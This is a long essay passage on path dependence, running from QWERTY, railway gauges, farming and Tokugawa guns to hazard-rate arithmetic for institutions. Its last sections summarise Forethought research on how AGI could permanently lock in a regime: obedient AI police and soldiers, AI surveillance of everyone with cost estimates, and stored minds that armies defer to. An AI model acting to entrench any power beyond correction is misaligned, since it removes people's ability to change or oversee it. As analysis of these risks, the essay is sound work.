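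So the claim that the world is stuck with a much worse keyboard looks wrong, but David's account of how QWERTY won holds up better. Puffert points out that this account depends on who taught people to type. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that the makers of rival machines could have given lessons, which would have made QWERTY's head start with typing teachers matter less. But they offer no evidence that manufacturers did so in the years when QWERTY became dominant.

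What people could have known at the time matters more to the question of lasting control than which keyboard is faster. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis note that many early choices last without doing any harm, and that people regret others only because of things they could not have known when they chose. The two economists are sceptical only about lasting mistakes that people could have avoided, which they think are rare because someone can usually profit by preventing them.

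Another of Arthur's examples, which Puffert reproduces, illustrates how this could work. Technology A is worth 10 points to its first buyer and gains 0.1 with each adoption, while B starts at 4 and gains 0.3. If buyers look only at present value, they all choose A, although B would be worth more with over 30 adoptions. A firm that owned B could prevent this by making up the difference for the first 20 buyers, at a total cost of 63 points. If it waited until 90 people had bought A, it would have to subsidise 50 buyers at a cost of about 380 points.

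A far-sighted owner therefore has a real opportunity, which becomes more expensive with delay. But the owner has to know early that B will turn out better, and Puffert replies that people seldom know this about new, unproven technologies.

In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, a reply to his critics, David (1999) makes lack of foresight part of the definition of path dependence. Either nobody deliberately chose the outcome, or whoever chose it gave little weight to the consequences that interest us today. On this definition, the classic cases of path dependence can't also be cases of leverage, however long their effects last.

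### A gauge from the coal mines

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, has lasted longer than QWERTY, and its origin is less disputed. Over half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. Puffert traces this to George Stephenson, the British engineer who built some of the first modern railways. Stephenson had worked with that gauge on primitive tramways serving coal mines near Newcastle, and he went on using it. Most later engineers have favoured a wider gauge.

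None of the track or rolling stock from Stephenson's time is still in use. But railways almost never replace all their track and wheels at once, so each new part has to fit the old ones that remain. New lines also need to connect with old ones. As a result, trains now run at 300 kilometres an hour on a gauge first used for horse-drawn coal carts more than two hundred years ago.

That speed is a reason to doubt how much the choice of gauge mattered. If Stephenson's gauge had made fast trains impossible, railway companies would have had a strong motive to replace it. They can make such a change together when the benefits are large enough. In 1886 the railways of the American South converted more than 11,000 miles of track in about two days so that their trains could run through to the North. Standards may tend to last longest when they cause little inconvenience.

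David himself warns against treating keyboards and gauges as typical. He calls them useful illustrations, but thinks political, cultural and environmental events disrupt most such arrangements more often.

### Did the plough shape attitudes to women?

Values might last longer than technical standards, because parents can pass them on after the original reason for them has gone. One of the best-known studies of this idea is about the plough. The economist Ester Boserup suggested that ploughing gave men a larger advantage in farm work than hoeing did, because it takes a good deal of upper-body strength. Women in plough-using societies would then have worked more at home, and beliefs about their proper role could have lasted after people left farming.

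Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn tested this in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013). They took ethnographers' records of which peoples traditionally used the plough and matched those peoples to present-day populations by language. They then compared countries, allowing for differences in income and the old societies' other features. The proportion of women in the labour force in 2000 was about 15 percentage points lower where everyone's ancestors had used the plough than where nobody's had.

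Societies that already held unequal views of men and women might have been more willing to adopt the plough, so the three economists also used the land's suitability for different crops as an instrument for plough use. Wheat and barley benefit much more from ploughing than millet or root crops do, and a society's attitudes don't determine which crops its soil suits. The economists also studied the children of immigrants, who share the same laws and labour market. Women whose parents came from plough-using societies were less likely to work outside the home.

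The economic historian Morgan Kelly criticised research of this kind in *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019). He objected, as Zhao did about distances from Wittenberg, that neighbouring places are alike, so fifty countries may provide far less than fifty independent pieces of evidence. Kelly took more than two dozen published studies and replaced their historical variables with artificial noise that varied gradually across the map. In many cases the noise predicted modern outcomes at least as well as the real history did.

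Defenders of this research reply that an effect can exist even if studies overstate their certainty about it, and that some study designs are much less exposed to the problem. Comparing the children of immigrants within one country is better than comparing countries, since the children share their surroundings. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because their parents' home countries may still be neighbours and share a religion or a history of conquest. The plough probably had some lasting effect on attitudes, but the figure of 15 points could easily be too high.

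Even if the figure is right, it is small next to the change in the twentieth century, when the share of American women in the labour force rose from about a fifth in 1900 to about three-fifths by 2000. An old influence can still affect how countries differ from one another while all of them move a long way from where they started. Any effect the plough had on women's employment thousands of years later was also unintended.

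### Constitutions, states and religions

Founders of institutions often do think about later generations, so they are better candidates for deliberate influence. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead within about 19 years, and proposed that every constitution expire after that long.

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied the constitutions of independent states since 1789 in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). They estimated that about half end by the age of 18 or 19 and only about a fifth reach 50. The American constitution, in force since 1789, is very unusual.

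In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Garfinkel accepts that decisions made when the US constitution was written have mattered for more than two hundred years, both in the United States and in the countries that copied it. He also mentions that Confucianism began as one of several competing philosophies in ancient China and still influences Chinese politics. But he doubts that such effects last on the longest timescales. Ancient Egypt was a dominant power for thousands of years, yet he thinks its culture now makes little difference to the world. He says states seem to have "some sort of half-life". He knows of no clear case in which an important decision about a technology's design could have gone either way and then lasted for a very long time.

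Religions have often lasted longer than states. Buddhism, Christianity and Islam have all outlived the governments under which they began. But religions end too. Egyptians worshipped some of the same gods for about three thousand years, and the last known hieroglyphic inscription dates from AD 394.

We can also easily overestimate how long ideas last, because we hear most about the ones that survived. The followers of Mozi, who taught impartial concern for everyone, were among the Confucians' main rivals, but they had disappeared as an organised school within a few centuries. Someone founding a philosophy in China in 400 BC could not have assumed that it would last as long as Confucianism.

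### The arithmetic of survival

Garfinkel's half-life can be made precise with a hazard rate, the chance per year that an arrangement which has lasted so far will end. If the hazard rate h stays constant, the chance of surviving t years is

S(t) = (1 − h)^t

An arrangement with a 1% chance of ending each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a millennium. Its half-life is 69 years. The first row of the table uses the rate at which half of all constitutions would be gone after 18 years.

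| Hazard rate per year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 100 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 18 years | 2% | almost none | almost none |
| 1% | 69 years | 37% | 0.004% | almost none |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 90% | 37% | almost none |
| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 99% | 90% | almost none |
| one in a billion | 690 million years | almost certain | almost certain | 99.9% |

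A constant rate seems to fit some historical cases fairly well. Samuel Arbesman, in *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), found that an empire's risk of collapse did not depend on its age, and that empires lasted about 220 years on average. That implies a hazard rate of about 0.45% a year and a 1% chance of lasting a millennium.

The risk that a constitution will end seems to fall a little with age. A constant annual risk of 3.8% would leave about 15% of constitutions in force after fifty years, and Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimate a somewhat higher share. This need not mean that constitutions grow stronger with age. If half of all constitutions faced an annual risk of 5% and half faced 0.1%, more than 99% of those surviving after a century would belong to the sturdier half. The average risk among the survivors would be far lower than at the start, even though no individual constitution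 had become safer.

The last two rows of the table help explain why a record of centuries is such weak evidence about millions of years. An institution with an annual hazard rate of 0.01% would have a 95% chance of lasting 500 years, and one with a rate of one in a billion would almost certainly last that long. So if an institution has lasted 500 years, that gives us hardly any reason to think it has one rate rather than the other. Yet over a million years, an institution with the higher rate would almost certainly end, while one with the lower rate would almost certainly survive.

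Longer records help, but not nearly enough. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an arrangement needs a hazard rate of about one in 1.4 million per year. Written history covers only about five thousand years, so no human institution's survival could show that its rate is that low. The record may also be missing the kind of plague or war that happens once in twenty thousand years.

Historical evidence cannot establish that an institution will last a million years. Nor does it rule this out, because a future institution could outlast past ones if something removed the usual reasons institutions end. Anyone who predicts stability on that scale needs an argument about those reasons.

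### When the name outlasts the purpose

Lempel asked Garfinkel whether long-lived institutions had kept doing what their founders wanted. Garfinkel thinks the American founders would be horrified by much of what they would find today, perhaps including the power of the presidency. But he thinks they would be glad that the separation of powers, which was central to their design, still exists.

The electoral college is a less encouraging case, because it has lasted more than two centuries but no longer serves the purpose Alexander Hamilton described. He defended it as a way for well-informed electors to choose a president using their own judgement. Parties now nominate the electors, and nearly all of them vote as pledged. The electoral college still decides elections, sometimes against the national popular vote.

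Religions can change in similar ways. In 1179 a council of the Catholic Church denied Christian burial to people notorious for lending at interest. The Church still exists, but it no longer treats ordinary mortgage lending as a sin. Theologians may debate whether its teaching developed faithfully or simply changed, but the medieval condemnation did not permanently prevent lending at interest.

Estimates of how long institutions last will therefore overstate how long their founders' aims last. If an institution has a 1% chance of ending each year, and a separate 1% chance each year of ceasing to serve its original purpose, it has about a 37% chance of surviving a century but only about a 13% chance of surviving and still serving that purpose.

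An effect can also outlast the institution that produced it. Garfinkel may underrate Egypt's lasting influence, because the Latin alphabet descends, through Phoenician and Greek, from signs that people in or near Egypt adapted from hieroglyphs nearly four thousand years ago. Egyptian writing has therefore affected most of the world, even though the pharaohs' state is gone. But no pharaoh intended this, and it hasn't benefited the gods or dynasties that the inscriptions honoured.

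Exact agreement with a founder's wishes may be too strict a test of influence. Garfinkel suggests a looser test for Confucius, which is whether he would think some aspects of Chinese society are closer to what he hoped for than if his teaching had never caught on. Garfinkel tends to think he would, but admits that the modern world is so different that the comparison is hard to make. The test also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can say with much confidence what China would be like today if the followers of Mozi had won.

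## Have technologies closed off the way back without anyone choosing it?

Founders have seldom managed to hold later people to their plans, but some changes that nobody planned have proved almost impossible to undo. Farming is the clearest example. Although rich coasts and rivers can feed many more, foragers often live at around one person per ten square kilometres. At that density, the world's ice-free land would support about 13 million people, fewer than two in every thousand alive today. The rest could not go back to foraging even if everyone agreed to try.

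Farming ruled out a return to foraging through both dependence and competition, though early farmers never collectively decided that it should. Dependence can rule out a return when people build so much on an invention that they can't remove it without wrecking the rest. Competition can do so when people who refuse an invention lose out to neighbours who adopt it.

### How farming became hard to leave

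Imagine a valley of 1,000 square kilometres that feeds 100 foragers but could feed 5,000 people if they grew wheat. They start farming, and their numbers grow by 0.2% a year. At that rate they take nearly 2,000 years to fill the valley, and no generation sees the population rise by more than about 5%. Giving up wheat becomes harder so gradually that nobody could name the year in which it became too late. The first farmers' grandchildren could do it without much trouble. After about 350 years, though, the valley holds 200 people, and half of them would have to leave or starve if they went back to foraging. Once the valley is full, 49 in every 50 would.

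Farmers also clear the woods, and their children don't learn to live off them. *The rise of complex societies* (Corning, 2019) makes a broader version of this point about modern societies, which meet their members' basic needs through an elaborate division of labour and a stock of tools, some of them very old.

Farming could persist without making people better off. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, the political scientist Allan Dafoe said that the median person's health and welfare probably fell between the agricultural revolution and the industrial one. Skeletal evidence supports this for the early period. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) estimated that early European farmers were nearly 4 centimetres shorter than earlier foragers, after allowing for genetic differences.

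A group of 100 healthy foragers is at a disadvantage against 5,000 badly fed farmers who want the same land. Selina Brace and colleagues (2019) found from ancient DNA that farmers who reached Britain from the continent about 6,000 years ago largely replaced the people already there. The DNA doesn't show whether violence, disease or greater numbers caused this. The speed of change also varied from place to place. In Germany, Ruth Bollongino and colleagues (2013) studied a cave where farmers and foragers both buried their dead, and concluded that the two groups had lived in the same region for about 2,000 years after farming arrived.

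### Did hierarchy have to follow?

Farming societies were, on average, less equal than foraging ones. Timothy Kohler and colleagues (2017) compared house sizes at 63 archaeological sites. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all houses are the same size and approaches 1 when one house takes up nearly all the space. The typical figure was 0.17 for foragers, 0.27 for small-scale gardeners and 0.35 for farmers. House size is a rough guide to wealth, but the pattern agrees with most other evidence.

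In *Against the Grain* (2017), the political scientist James C. Scott argues that this took much longer than is usually assumed. People in Mesopotamia had crops and settled villages some four thousand years before they had states, and for much of that time they combined farming with hunting, fishing and herding. Scott thinks states depended on grain in particular. Wheat ripens above ground at a predictable time, so a tax collector can see it, measure it and carry it off, whereas a farmer can leave cassava in the soil for up to two years. Even after states formed, many subjects ran away, and early states often collapsed.

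The economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali tested a similar idea in *The Origin of the State* (2022). They found that hierarchy was more common where cereals were much more productive than roots and tubers, and that fertile land by itself made little difference. On this account, farming favoured rulers only where it produced food they could take.

The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow go further in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They note that experiments suggest people could have domesticated wheat within 200 years, but that in the Middle East it took about 3,000, as though people were in no hurry to commit to farming. They describe settlements in what is now Ukraine that housed many thousands of people around 4000 BC, with no obvious palaces or signs of a ruling class. Native peoples on the Pacific coast of North America, by contrast, had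 nobles and slaves but lived mainly on fish.

Graeber and Wengrow also describe how many communities in Britain, after several centuries of growing cereals, largely gave them up around 3300 BC and went back to gathering hazelnuts. Cereal farming did not recover on a large scale for well over a thousand years. Archaeologists disagree about how complete the change was, since some Scottish islanders seem to have kept growing barley, and the people who gave up cereals still kept cattle and pigs.

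These cases are good evidence that farming did not force one political system on everybody. Critics complain that Graeber and Wengrow choose favourable examples and infer too much from the absence of palaces, but even a few sound examples would refute the claim that farming always leads to hierarchy. The cases are much weaker evidence that a crowded society could have stopped farming. Britain's population was small and had probably been falling when its people turned to hazelnuts, so their situation resembled the imaginary valley's near the beginning of its history.

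### Crick's frozen accident

Biology provides a much older case of dependence. Cells build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, following instructions in their genes. A gene is a string of chemical letters, of which there are four kinds, and the cell reads them three at a time. Each group of three, called a codon, stands for an amino acid or marks the end of the protein. Nearly all living things read the 64 codons the same way.

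In *The Origin of the Genetic Code* (1968), Francis Crick suggested that the genetic code shared by living things might be a "frozen accident". The first cells made only a few crude proteins, so they could survive a change in which amino acid a codon specified. Their descendants came to rely on many finely adapted proteins, and any change in the code would have altered most of them at once.

An ordinary mutation changes one place in one gene, but a change in how a cell reads a codon takes effect everywhere that codon appears. The genes of the gut bacterium *E. coli* contain about 1.3 million codons, and each type appears about 20,000 times on average. If the cell began to read one type as a different amino acid, and only 1% of the substitutions did serious damage, it would have about 200 serious faults at once. Even if the new code were better in the long run, the cell would probably die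 before its genes could adapt.

Biologists have since found that the code isn't completely frozen. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, have their own small set of genes, in which one of the usual stop codons stands for an amino acid. Human mitochondrial genes specify only 13 proteins, so a change there does far less harm. Some yeasts and single-celled pond organisms also differ from the standard code. A codon can become so rare that hardly any protein depends on it, and then acquire a new meaning with little harm.

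The code's details may also have owed less to chance than Crick supposed, if natural selection shaped them before the code froze. Stephen Freeland and Laurence Hurst (1998) compared the code with a million randomly generated ones and found only one that was better at limiting the damage from copying errors.

Biologists can now change the genetic code on purpose. Julius Fredens and colleagues (2019) built a strain of *E. coli* by replacing three codons with synonyms at more than 18,000 places. The same laboratory later gave the vacant codons new meanings. The bacteria survived, though they grew more slowly. Something that cannot be changed one step at a time can therefore still be changed by someone able to rewrite everything that depends on it. Similarly, the railways of the American South could change their gauge only by moving all their track together.

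### How competition forces a choice

Dependence explains why farmers couldn't stop, but not why people who had never farmed so often ended up farming too. Dafoe gave a general answer in 2015 while defending technological determinism, the view that technology develops partly by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it.

Most historians and sociologists of technology had come to treat technological determinism as a mistake. Some earlier writers had described technology almost as if it had a will of its own. Their critics, known as social constructivists, responded by studying closely how people made things. They found rival designs, dead ends and arguments, and nothing that made the modern bicycle, for example, inevitable. Dafoe notes that scholars who study events closely tend to find choice, while those who study long periods tend to find determinism. He thinks both can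 be right at the scale they study.

Dafoe explains this by selection among societies. A society can ignore a new technology or use it however it likes, until a neighbour uses it in a way that brings more wealth or military power. The society then has to copy that neighbour or risk losing its resources to it. Dafoe accepts the old saying that technology merely opens a door, and adds that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Environmental limits also select among societies, because one that beats its rivals may still ruin its own land.

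In *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, Bertram similarly says that more advanced technology raises a society's chance of surviving conflict and competition. Even a small difference in that chance has a large effect if it lasts. Suppose that refusing a technology adds one percentage point to the chance that a society will succumb in any given decade. Over 70 years, 93% of the societies that refused it would escape this extra danger, so someone studying a single lifetime would hardly notice it. Only 37% would escape it over 1,000 years, and about 5% over 3,000 years.

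A threat can work without being carried out. If a ruler buys cannon for fear of a neighbour, Dafoe counts this as competition, but a critic could equally blame the ruler's belief in military greatness, and Dafoe admits that the two are hard to tell apart. His British example has a similar problem. He cites the historian Thomas Hughes on how local power stations suited British ideas of local government until the cost became excessive, and says this lasted up to the Second World War. But in 1926 Parliament set up the board that built the national grid, which suggests that ordinary concern about costs drove much of the change in peacetime.

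### Did Japan give up the gun?

Dafoe therefore looked for a society that had openly gone against what competition required, and chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers from 1603 to 1867. In his telling, Japan had guns and cannon, but the shogunate gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until people forgot how. This lasted about two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Dafoe concludes that Japan had a choice only until stronger countries decided to take it away.

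Specialists in the period say much of this is wrong. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, traces the story to a 1979 book by Noel Perrin, a professor of English, and reports that Japanese historians have rejected it for lack of evidence. The ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi did order peasants to hand over swords and guns in 1588, but in practice his officials mostly tried to stop them carrying swords, which marked out the warrior class, and let them keep guns for hunting. In 1633 the lord of Kumamoto even fined ordinary villagers who failed to carry a short sword.

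Domain records contain plenty of guns:

| Place | Year | Guns in villagers' hands |
|---|---|---|
| Major parts of Kumamoto | 1634 | 1,630 |
| Major parts of Kumamoto | 1641 | 2,173 |
| Matsumoto | 1687 | over 1,000 (the warriors had 200) |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1745 | 436, among 955 households |
| Shiiba mountain villages | 1836 | 586 |

Villagers used guns mainly against boars, deer and other animals that damaged crops, and seldom shot at people. Enomoto attributes this restraint to harsh punishments, village controls over who could have a gun, and an informal understanding between lords and peasants that neither would fire on the other. Gunmaking also continued. *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, from Japan's Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism, describes tight limits on making and owning weapons but says that gunsmiths kept supplying the shogunate.

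Japan kept the gun but stopped competing to improve it. With no foreign army at the border and no wars between the domains, rulers had little reason to pay for better weapons. The historian Toru Hoya describes a second introduction of firearms in the nineteenth century. After Britain defeated China in the Opium War, some Japanese gunners began to study Western methods. In 1855 the shogunate planned to make 10,000 guns at a new armoury, and within a few years domains were importing rifles.

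In a British test that Hoya reproduces, twenty men fired ten shots each at a large target 400 yards away. They hit it 4.5% of the time with smoothbore muskets and 52.5% with Minié rifles, a French design from the late 1840s. In 1866 the domain of Choshu, whose troops carried new rifles and no spears, held off the shogunate's army. Choshu and its allies then won the civil war of 1868–69, and a conscription law of 1873 replaced the samurai with a national army.

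The corrected history weakens Dafoe's example because it shows that Japan did not deliberately give up a major weapon for two centuries. The Minié rifle was only a few years old when Perry arrived, so Japan's weakness in 1853 came more from its lack of modern industry than from any old policy on guns. But the history also strengthens the example, because Dafoe's mechanism worked inside Japan as well as from outside. Once the domains were fighting again, those that adopted the new weapons and organisation won.

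Competition did not determine what kind of country Japan would become. Siam, now Thailand, also modernised under pressure from European empires, but it kept its existing dynasty and had no revolution. Japan's present gun laws came from the American-led occupation after 1945 rather than from competition. The occupation ordered the government to disarm the population, and by March 1946 officials had collected nearly 400,000 rifles and 900,000 swords. The rules that followed became the basis of the current law. The occupiers wanted to stop a defeated enemy from being a threat, and a peacetime society with hardly any guns was a by-product.

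### Technologies that people have declined

AI Impacts has collected examples of "resisted technological temptations", technologies that people have held back from despite apparently strong incentives. They include nuclear power, geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate) and vaccine trials in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. We would expect few cases of long restraint if competition always forced people to adopt useful technologies.

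People have restrained different parts of genetic engineering for very different lengths of time. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. As far as anyone knows, biologists complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of this work could resume under safeguards, including weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the next few years, as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 patients could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria.

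That pause lasted seven months, but restraint on making inherited genetic changes to humans has lasted much longer. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Françoise Baylis and colleagues (2020) found 75 countries that prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and none that explicitly allowed it.

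Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that early discussion of genetic engineering may have set norms that were useful later. Lempel agreed that some norms from the 1970s had survived, but he thought others were out of date, and he pointed to dangerous experiments that the norms did not cover. He found it hard to say how much good the norms had done.

Restraint was probably easier here because a country loses little by waiting. Edited children would take about twenty years to grow into workers or soldiers, and nobody yet knows how to give them much of an advantage. Insulin offered an immediate profit, and biologists had reasonable evidence that they could make it safely.

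Biological weapons are a harder test for Dafoe's argument, because the United States ended its programme in 1969 while its main rival, the Soviet Union, continued. Most countries later joined a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. The United States still outlasted the Soviet Union. It lost very little by giving up biological weapons, because they are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them, and because it still had nuclear weapons.

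Dafoe could fairly reply that his theory only covers technologies that give an advantage. But this makes the theory hard to refute if people judge which technologies were advantageous by which ones spread. A proper test would require judging the advantage before the technology spreads. The record of restraint is also short. Fifty years is a long time in politics, but a selection effect of one percentage point per decade would barely show by then.

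### Costly to refuse, but nobody's choice

Dependence and competition can both produce lock-in by Forethought's definition, but neither gives early people control over what follows. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that someone in 10,000 BC who wanted farming to turn out well would have been even less able to influence it than a reformer at the start of the Industrial Revolution. People took up farming independently in at least half a dozen parts of the world, so stopping it in one place would not have prevented it from arising elsewhere.

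Being first also gives a limited advantage. Garfinkel notes that Britain's early lead in industry made it extremely dominant, but that it had lost much of that position two hundred years later. Competition favoured countries that used steam and steel, and Germany and the United States could use them just as well as Britain. If anything, competition tends to erase the first adopter's advantages.

Dafoe compares history to a system that may push back against an effort with equal force, so he thinks people who want to change its direction should look for places where it won't. He also suspects that many claims of path dependence in technology are exaggerated, because some designs were always going to be cheaper or work better. If he is right, early choices will often have had the least effect on the outcomes that are hardest to escape.

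Even very strong pressure leaves room for exceptions. A few hundred Hadza in Tanzania still live mostly by foraging. The Amish, a Christian group in North America who refuse cars and mains electricity, numbered about 400,000 in 2024, and their population doubles roughly every twenty years. They sell to neighbours who drive, use modern hospitals, and are protected by an army they won't join. They would therefore be in much greater danger if everyone lived as they do, but their neighbours lose nothing by leaving them alone.

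## What would a technology have to do to prevent later change?

Most early choices stopped mattering because something undid them, such as rivals copying the leader's machines, or founders dying and leaving heirs who wanted something else. To make a choice last, a technology would have to counter every such cause.

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four reasons why past governments have ended: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and internal rebellion. They don't claim the list is complete. They argue that AGI could make it possible to remove all four, in which case the instability of past governments would be weak evidence that future ones will be unstable.

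A technology would have to remove almost all the causes of later change. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs a yearly chance of ending of about one in ten million. The empires in Arbesman's study ended at more than 40,000 times that rate.

The risks from separate causes also roughly add up, so removing most of the causes does little to make a government permanent. Suppose each of the four causes has a 0.1% chance of ending a government in any year. Together they give the government a half-life of about 170 years. Removing three of them raises the half-life to about 690 years, but its chance of lasting a million years is still practically zero.

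### Foreign intervention

Foreign armies have ended many regimes. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec Empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their native allies conquered it. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime just by living better. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. They also mention Japan after 1853, though they repeat the story that the country had almost given up guns.

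A world government would face no foreign threats. Such a government has not been technologically feasible for very long, so we can't infer much from the fact that nobody has created one. The case for lasting lock-in only requires that it be possible if a large enough part of the world wanted it.

Countries seldom trust each other to keep a bargain, so they may not want a lasting one. AGI might help, because two governments could jointly design AI systems to enforce an agreement and give those systems the weapons to do so. MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, describes treaties of this kind between countries that otherwise stay independent. Each side would have to verify that all the other's military and police machines will follow the treaty, and that requires much better methods than we have for determining an AI system's goals.

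### Ageing and death

According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan thinks past totalitarian regimes ended either because a foreign power defeated them or because new leaders made them less totalitarian. The main examples of change under new leaders are the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao.

Caplan (Econlib, 2005) explains how the two causes are connected. A totalitarian state with freer rivals has to let its future leaders learn from the outside world, or it will fall dangerously behind. But what they learn may destroy their belief in the system they will run. He concludes that the great dangers are any technology that helps solve the problem of succession and any movement towards world government.

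It is less clear how much ageing shortens the typical dictator's rule. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

This doesn't refute Caplan, because most dictators lose power in other ways first. Suppose a ruler has a 10% chance each year of losing power to rivals and a 2% chance of dying of ageing. He would last a little over eight years on average, and an end to ageing would add less than two. But if his police cut the risk from rivals to 0.1% a year, he would last about 48 years on average with ageing and about 1,000 without it. Longer lives would therefore help most in regimes where the ruler had little risk of losing power to rivals.

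Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, uses North Korea to show how succession introduces change. The country's leaders tried to keep the regime as it was, but each new one differed in personality, health and abilities. The example also shows that a leader's death need not bring much change, since the regime has survived two successions by keeping power in one family.

AGI could remove the problem of rulers dying if it sped up medical research enough to end ageing, or if AI systems took over governing. Such systems wouldn't age, and storing copies in many places would make them hard for an attacker to destroy. MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, had been able to upload his mind or train a close imitation of it. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and MacAskill thinks such a regime could have lasted indefinitely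 without outside interference.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman note that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. This weakens the example, since the members of a Politburo made up of Stalins would have good reason to fear one another. Partly for this reason, the three researchers expect newly designed AI systems to allow more control than copies of human brains.

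### New technologies that favour new values

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give farming and the printing press as examples of technologies that changed which values could spread. This source of change would end at technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which people have invented essentially all major technologies. A technology counts as major here only if its invention could cause a large shift in power. MacAskill expects the upheaval to decline before then, because discoveries will become rarer as fewer remain to be made.

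He compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, though the ball always settles. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks past change guarantees future change. But we know how a roulette wheel works, and we don't know how many important discoveries remain. A government might also mistake a long lull in discovery for the end of it. In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson thought most of the great principles of physics had probably already been established. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the following year.

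Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore don't rely on maturity alone. They think a new technology can change a society's values mainly when competing groups are fairly evenly matched, so that a small advantage decides which one grows. If one coalition is already dominant and can make as many loyal AI systems as it likes, they find it implausible that an invention would help a powerless group overtake it.

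They also expect values to affect what AI systems can do much less than they affect what people can do. A king may need subjects who believe that God appointed him, because otherwise they would resent his privileges. An AI system could have the goal of keeping him on the throne and would serve him equally well without any religion.

Even a dominant institution could find that its goals conflict. Suppose it aims to stay in power, to do what its human population wants, and not to interfere with what those people believe. If a new technology leads them to want a different government, the institution will have to give up one of these goals. A government that cared only about staying in power would not face this conflict, so humane values may be harder to lock in than brutal ones.

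### Internal rebellion

Every past ruler has depended on other people to carry out orders. In 1917, soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep shooting at crowds and joined them instead, and the tsar's government fell within days. If AI systems that shared a regime's goals did the work of soldiers and police, nobody in those roles could turn against it.

MacAskill describes how a dominant power might use AGI to preserve a constitution. The power would train an AI system to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It would then build all military and police machines to obey the constitution, to consult that system when the meaning was unclear, and to stop anyone from building machines that obeyed anything else.

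People outside the regime could still rebel, so the regime would also need far more power than they had. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider the extreme case in which a separate AI system watches each person all the time. They estimate that renting at least about as much computing power as a human brain has cost roughly $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, around seven times the world's annual output.

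However, they cite estimates that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. After one decade at the slow end of that range, watching everybody would cost a little more than the world's annual output, and at the fast end it would cost about 2% of it. They also expect AGI to make the world much richer. Watching everybody would therefore be affordable if progress continued quickly, but it could remain expensive if progress were slower.

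They think much less surveillance would probably be enough. A dominant institution might only have to stop people from acquiring enough military power to threaten it, and from leaving for parts of space it didn't yet control. Their main doubt is about hacking, because an attack that would do limited damage in a decentralised world might bring down a centralised one.

An institution could make violent overthrow practically impossible and still let people change its policies by voting. This would lock in the voting system, but not the policies people choose.

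### From written rules to stored minds

Even a government that nobody could overthrow might lose track of its original goals. Writing has been the best protection against this so far. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that the Bible's writers have more influence on today's world than people who lived before writing. But we can't ask the Bible's writers about moral problems that new technologies have raised, and the text isn't detailed enough to work out what they would have thought.

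Constitutions have the same weakness. The Fourth Amendment to the American constitution, ratified in 1791, forbids unreasonable searches of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects". The Supreme Court decided in 1928 that tapping a telephone line from outside a house was not a search, but in 1967 it decided that listening in on a call from a public telephone box was. Telephones didn't exist when the amendment was written, so its words alone couldn't settle the matter.

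A stored mind could answer new questions. It could be a whole-brain emulation, which is a digital copy of a brain detailed enough to think as the original person did, or an AI system trained for the purpose. The AI system could discuss difficult cases at length with an institution's founders, keep a large record of their views, and use it to predict what they would say about other cases. MacAskill compares this to bringing back the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them what they meant.

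A stored copy of Hamilton's mind could have objected as soon as parties began to nominate pledged electors. But his objection would have been only one opinion among many unless somebody had to obey him. MacAskill's proposal therefore also has the police and army defer to the stored mind.

Some values are unsuitable for lock-in. For example, a person might object to locking anything in, or favour a way of making decisions that can't stay stable for long.

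### How copies protect each other

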